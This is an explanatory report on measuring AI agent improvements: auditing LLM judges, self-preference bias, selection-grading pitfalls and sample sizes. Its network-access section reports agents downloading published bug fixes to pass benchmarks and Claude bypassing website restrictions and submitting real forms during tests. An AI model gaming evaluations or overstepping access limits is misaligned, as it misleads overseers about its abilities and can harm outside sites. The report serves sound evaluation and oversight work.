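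The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act, includes requirements for elicitation. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, commits signatories to at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations, including suitable scaffolds, tools and amounts of computation. Each company's elicitation must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which the company expects others to use it. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for insufficient elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

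Freehand shows that state-of-the-art elicitation changes over time. An evaluator who tested GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.1 only in Codex, its maker's scaffold, would have underestimated its score by about 8 points. It therefore makes sense to test a minimal scaffold as well as an elaborate one.

A scaffold that halves the cost of an attempt also lets someone with a fixed budget make twice as many. In some kinds of misuse, such as breaking into a computer system, the attacker can see whether an attempt worked and does not need an AI judge. The relevant figure is then pass@N, which can be far higher than the average success rate of a single attempt.

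## What audits of judges and runs reveal about misleading gains

An agent's score can rise without its work improving. The judge may make more mistakes when grading a new version of the agent than it made with the old one, or the agent may have found the benchmark's answers online. Developers can use audits to look for these problems.

To audit a judge, a researcher collects attempts that a more reliable source has already marked as right or wrong. That source can be automatic tests, the final state of a database or a group of human experts. The judge assesses the same attempts without seeing the marks, and the researcher counts separately how many wrong attempts it approves and how many right ones it rejects. The separate counts matter because a useless judge can still have high overall accuracy. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate.

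To audit the runs, researchers read the records of individual attempts, including the successful ones, to find out how the agent got its result.

### The same judge with different agents

Li audited three AI judges on patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. All the agents ran in versions of mini-SWE-agent and differed mainly in their models and settings. Each judge read the bug report and the agent's patch, without running any code, and decided whether the patch fixed the bug. Li checked these decisions against the benchmark's tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

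| Judge | Working patches rejected (median agent) | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Failed patches accepted (range across agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.6% | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22.2% | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% |

With these error rates, all three judges would be poor at selecting working patches. If half of an agent's patches work, the formula for an imperfect judge implies that 66% of the patches GPT-6 Sol accepts would work, compared with 58% for Gemini and 57% for GPT-5 mini. Extra attempts could not raise the success rate above these percentages. A judge that compares attempts side by side, or runs the code, may do better.

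The wide ranges complicate comparisons between agents. On the same bug reports, all three judges accepted failed patches more often from agents with higher success rates (average rank correlation 0.82). The false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding scaffold, on the same bug reports.

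The cause is unclear. Strong agents may fail by narrower margins, which would make their failures more convincing, but the evidence for this is mixed. On web tasks, judges were more likely to accept a failed attempt if other agents had solved the task, but on the bug reports they were less likely to.

Li also tested whether an agent's own account of its work affects judges' verdicts. Showing judges the agent's final message along with the patch changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 to +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

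### Upgrades that the tests could not establish

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions with each of the three judges, for 60 comparisons in total. In eight of them, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. For example, all three judges put Claude Opus 4.5 at 10 to 16 points above Claude Opus 4, while the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points (95% interval −1.2 to +8.9). In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected.

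The eight upgrades may have been real. In six of them the tests also favoured the new version, but by too little to rule out chance. The judges also ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, so they are better at finding large differences than at choosing between two similar versions, which is usually the choice a developer faces after changing a prompt.

A judge can also confidently prefer the worse agent. In τ-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and the benchmark checks whether the database ends up in the right state. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%, a gap of nine points. As a judge, GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. Three other judges correctly preferred Claude but exaggerated the gap.

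GPT-6 Sol was applying a rule that the benchmark ignores. Under the written policy, an agent should not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Which judge is right depends on whether the developer defines success as a correct database or as full compliance with the policy.

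Combining judges helped on these tasks because they erred in opposite directions. Requiring at least three of the four judges to accept a conversation reduced the error in the retail comparison to 0.5 points. On the bug reports, where the judges shared a bias towards stronger agents, a majority vote was no more accurate than a typical single judge.

### Why an old calibration can misjudge a new agent

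A developer who has measured a judge's error rates can try to correct for them. If the judge accepts a share *q* of an agent's work, the corrected success rate is

(q − f) / (t − f)

where *t* and *f* are again the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong work. The correction works only if these rates are the same for the new agent as for the one the developer measured.

Suppose half of an agent's slide decks are right, and the judge accepts 80% of right decks and 40% of wrong ones. It accepts 60% overall, and the formula correctly estimates that 50% are right. The developer then adds a checking prompt that makes the slides neater but doesn't correct any figures. The wrong decks now look more convincing, so the judge accepts 50% of them. Its overall acceptance rate rises to 65%, a gain of 5 points with no change in correctness. If the developer applies the formula with the old error rates,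 it gives (0.65 − 0.4)/0.4, or 62.5%, which increases the false gain to 12.5 points.

The error grows because the formula divides it by *t* − *f*. The median difference was only 0.19 to 0.38 for the judges in Li's version comparisons. Correcting with the previous version's error rates increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Part of the increase came from ordinary noise, which the division also magnifies. In simulations where the judge's errors did not depend on the agent, the correction increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with about five in the real data.

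Some monitoring tools regularly give the judge a fixed set of old answers with known labels. This can reveal that the judge has changed, but finding out whether a new agent makes mistakes the judge is worse at spotting requires labels for the new agent's work.

Li's study has several limits. The benchmark's tests are imperfect, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts. GPT-5.5, which could see the maintainers' fix, disagreed with the tests on 23% of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted. Allowing for such disagreements hardly changed the link between an agent's ability and false acceptance, but GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human had reviewed the patches. The follow-up with OpenHands used the same 250 bug reports, so it does not show that the pattern holds on new ones.

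### Checking single requirements

Asking a judge about one requirement at a time makes its mistakes easier to find. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges this way with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checks. Each check pairs an agent's output with one requirement from a rubric, a list of what good work must do. Human annotators had labelled whether the output met the requirement. A judge's score is the average of its accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 50.

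Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at judging research reports, with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at judging records of coding agents, with 89.4. Human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as people. The coding records were harder to judge partly because they averaged 49,000 tokens, seven times as many as the reports, and the evidence for one requirement could be spread over many steps.

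A judge's small errors add up when a task has many requirements. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is right about each requirement 95% of the time would judge all ten requirements of a task correctly only 60% of the time. A scaffold that rejects any attempt the judge marks as failing a requirement would therefore discard a lot of good work.

The best judge also depends on the kind of work. GPT-5.4 ranked first on coding records but fifth on research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86 when judging whether a coding agent had produced what the user asked for, but 72 when judging whether it had used its tools properly. A developer who looks only at overall scores could choose the wrong judge for checking tool use.

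### Judges that can inspect the result

A judge that reads only a record of the work cannot check the record against the actual result. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could also use tools to inspect the result. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 attempts in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers repeated each agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state of its environment. The judge could then open files, query the database or look at the screen.

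The judges were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that are right with the share of right attempts that the judge accepts. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. If half of the attempts are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 67, so neither model was a useful judge without tools.

The gains were largest on PowerPoint tasks, where GPT-5 mini rose from 45 to 76 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 58 to 83. These figures come from only 42 attempts, but an improvement makes sense because a record of commands is poor evidence of what a slide looks like.

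Access to the environment can make up for a weaker judge model. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored higher than every model without them, including Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. Allowing it more rounds of interaction with the environment raised its scores on every type of task tested. More reasoning improved the judge less reliably. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

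A scaffold that makes several attempts already has a separate container for each, so it could let the judge inspect the containers directly. The judge should work on copies, since its checks could damage the files it is about to submit.

### Judges that favour similar models

Judges may favour their own work, a tendency called self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues, among others, reported it in 2024. It is hard to measure because a model that writes better answers should win more often. A judge may also approve its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than those of an equally capable model.

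*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family. The study used four families of older open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. For example, Gemma's answers won 54.3% of the time with the Gemma judge and 45.9% with the other three, counting ties as half a win.

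All four model families scored higher, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, when the judge came from the same family. Familiarity may explain much of this, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as other text. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Answer order was an even bigger problem, since swapping the answers changed the winner in 55% of cases.

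Other results suggest that favouritism depends on the judge having some clue about which model produced the output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models make selections instead of writing text, so judges had no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made the selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. In Li's data on web and customer-service agents, some judges favoured agents from their own model family and others were harder on them.

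Hiding model names and showing each pair in both orders takes little effort and removes two sources of error. Neither step removes the judge's familiarity with a writing style, so there is still a reason to use a judge from a different model family.

### When one judge both selects and grades

Using the same judge to select attempts and to grade them is more dangerous than self-preference, and it can produce misleading gains even if the judge doesn't favour any model's outputs. The selector picks the attempts it scores highest, including wrong ones, and a grader prone to the same errors then marks them as correct.

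In the earlier theoretical example, an agent succeeds half the time, and a judge accepts 80% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones. The measured gain from choosing among four attempts depends on who does the grading:

| Grader | One attempt | Best of four | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 50.0% | 65.6% | 15.6 |
| The judge that made the selection | 60.0% | 97.4% | 37.4 |
| Another judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes | 60.0% | 66.2% | 6.2 |

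The second row assumes that the judge gives the same verdict each time it sees an attempt, so it approves the submission unless it rejected all four attempts. Even with a judge that accepts half of all attempts regardless of quality, the approval rate would rise from 50% to 94%, although the selected attempts would be no better on average.

The independent judge underestimates the gain because its mistakes make right and wrong work look more alike. A developer deciding whether four attempts are worth the money is safer with an underestimate. Two models from the same family would probably fall between the last two rows, because they share some but not all mistakes.

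Patwardhan and colleagues avoided this problem in their GDPval experiment by having human experts grade the deliverables that GPT-5 had chosen.

### How reliable GDPval's automated grader is

Expert comparisons are too expensive for routine testing, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an experimental grading model to imitate them. The model agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the tasks themselves, because taste matters and two good slide decks can be hard to rank.

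If every comparison has a winner and mistakes are random, chance agreement is 50%, which puts the experts 21 points above chance and the automated grader 16. A gain that experts measure as 5 points would then measure as about 5 × 16/21, or 3.8 points, with the grader. That is an error of about 1.2 points in the measured gain, smaller than the 5-point difference in agreement between the experts and the grader.

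Systematic mistakes are a bigger concern, especially when testing a prompt that targets formatting. The grader's container lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so it displays some human-made files differently than intended. This could make the human version look worse than it is and raise the agent's win rate. The grader also has trouble with non-speech recordings. The researchers recommend human experts as the main graders and offer the automated grader as a cheaper substitute.

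### Network access as an ability and a source of error

An agent with network access may look up a fact it needs or download the published solution to its task, and the score alone does not show which it did.

In Liu and Han's early tests, agents fetched the published fix for the bug in most attempts. This added about 18 points to the overall score, assuming those attempts would otherwise have passed as often as attempts that never used the network. That is more than three times the gain from OpenAI's changes to GPT-5's prompt and scaffold.

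GDPval was less exposed to this problem because an office task such as a slide deck has no single correct version to copy. The paper also describes publishing the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks, but not the professionals' finished work.

When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, a language model scanned every run for signs of cheating, and a person then reviewed the flagged runs. If 20 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, and the scanner flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the reviewer would read 67 runs instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 cases. Nobody would know about the other two unless someone also read a random sample of the runs that the scanner hadn't flagged.

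METR also looked for scores that were too low. It read records from tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffold, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR then rescored those runs. Checking only tasks where Claude Code or Codex did badly could have tilted the comparison in their favour, but neither came out clearly ahead, so this possible bias does not weaken METR's conclusion.

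Live internet access also creates risks for people outside the test. Anthropic described such incidents in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Some of the sites belonged to the US government (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

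Allowing only GET requests reduces this risk but does not remove it, because some websites carry out an action when they receive one. Giving the agent saved copies of the pages it may need is safer. It also keeps the test the same between runs, since prices and other facts on live pages change. Shi and colleagues left most tasks that depend on such changing facts out of their benchmark for that reason. But saved pages do not test whether an agent can navigate the open web.

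### Checks for a real gain

Developers should test a new checking prompt on tasks that nobody looked at while writing it. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote their prompt after seeing which formatting errors GPT-5 made on GDPval. They say it applies to office tasks generally and does not overfit any particular question, but they report its effect only on the 220 published tasks, and the full benchmark has 1,100 others. At $86 per expert review, one comparison per task for each of the two versions of the agent would cost about $34,000 on 200 of those other tasks.

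The size of the expected gain determines how many tasks the test needs. Li gives a formula for the number of tasks that both versions should attempt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level:

n ≈ 7.85 × (δ − Δ²) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in success rates and δ is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If δ is 25%, detecting a 15-point gain takes about 80 tasks, a 10-point gain about 190 and a 5-point gain nearly 780. Few agent benchmarks have enough tasks to detect a 5-point gain.

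Running each version several times reduces the number of tasks needed, because some of the disagreement between versions is chance. If 13% of tasks change outcome between identical runs, as in Liu and Han's study, chance accounts for about half of the 25% disagreement. With four runs per version, about 470 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point gain, although the total number of attempts would more than double.

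Tests or people should grade the work where possible, with the version names hidden. Adding an AI judge saves little of this effort. In Li's simulated audits of 80 tasks, also using a judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks narrowed the interval around the difference between versions by only about 5%. If an AI judge has to do all the grading, it should come from a different model family than the agent and the selector, and the developer should measure its errors on work from both versions.

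Both versions also need the same budget. METR plotted each agent's score at many token limits from a single set of runs, counting every run that had not finished by a given limit as a failure. This shows whether one version scores higher only because it uses more tokens. This method can be unfair to agents that know their budget, because an agent with 8 million tokens may work more slowly than it would with 2 million.

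The developer can then check the records to see whether the change worked as intended. In the GDPval experiment, far more agents inspected their files as images after the change, so the prompt plausibly caused some of the improvement. If the win rate had risen without any increase in inspections, the developer would have needed another explanation. Reading a random sample of successful and failed attempts from both versions also helps, because someone who reads only the new version's failures will miss successes that came from a copied answer or a lenient judge.
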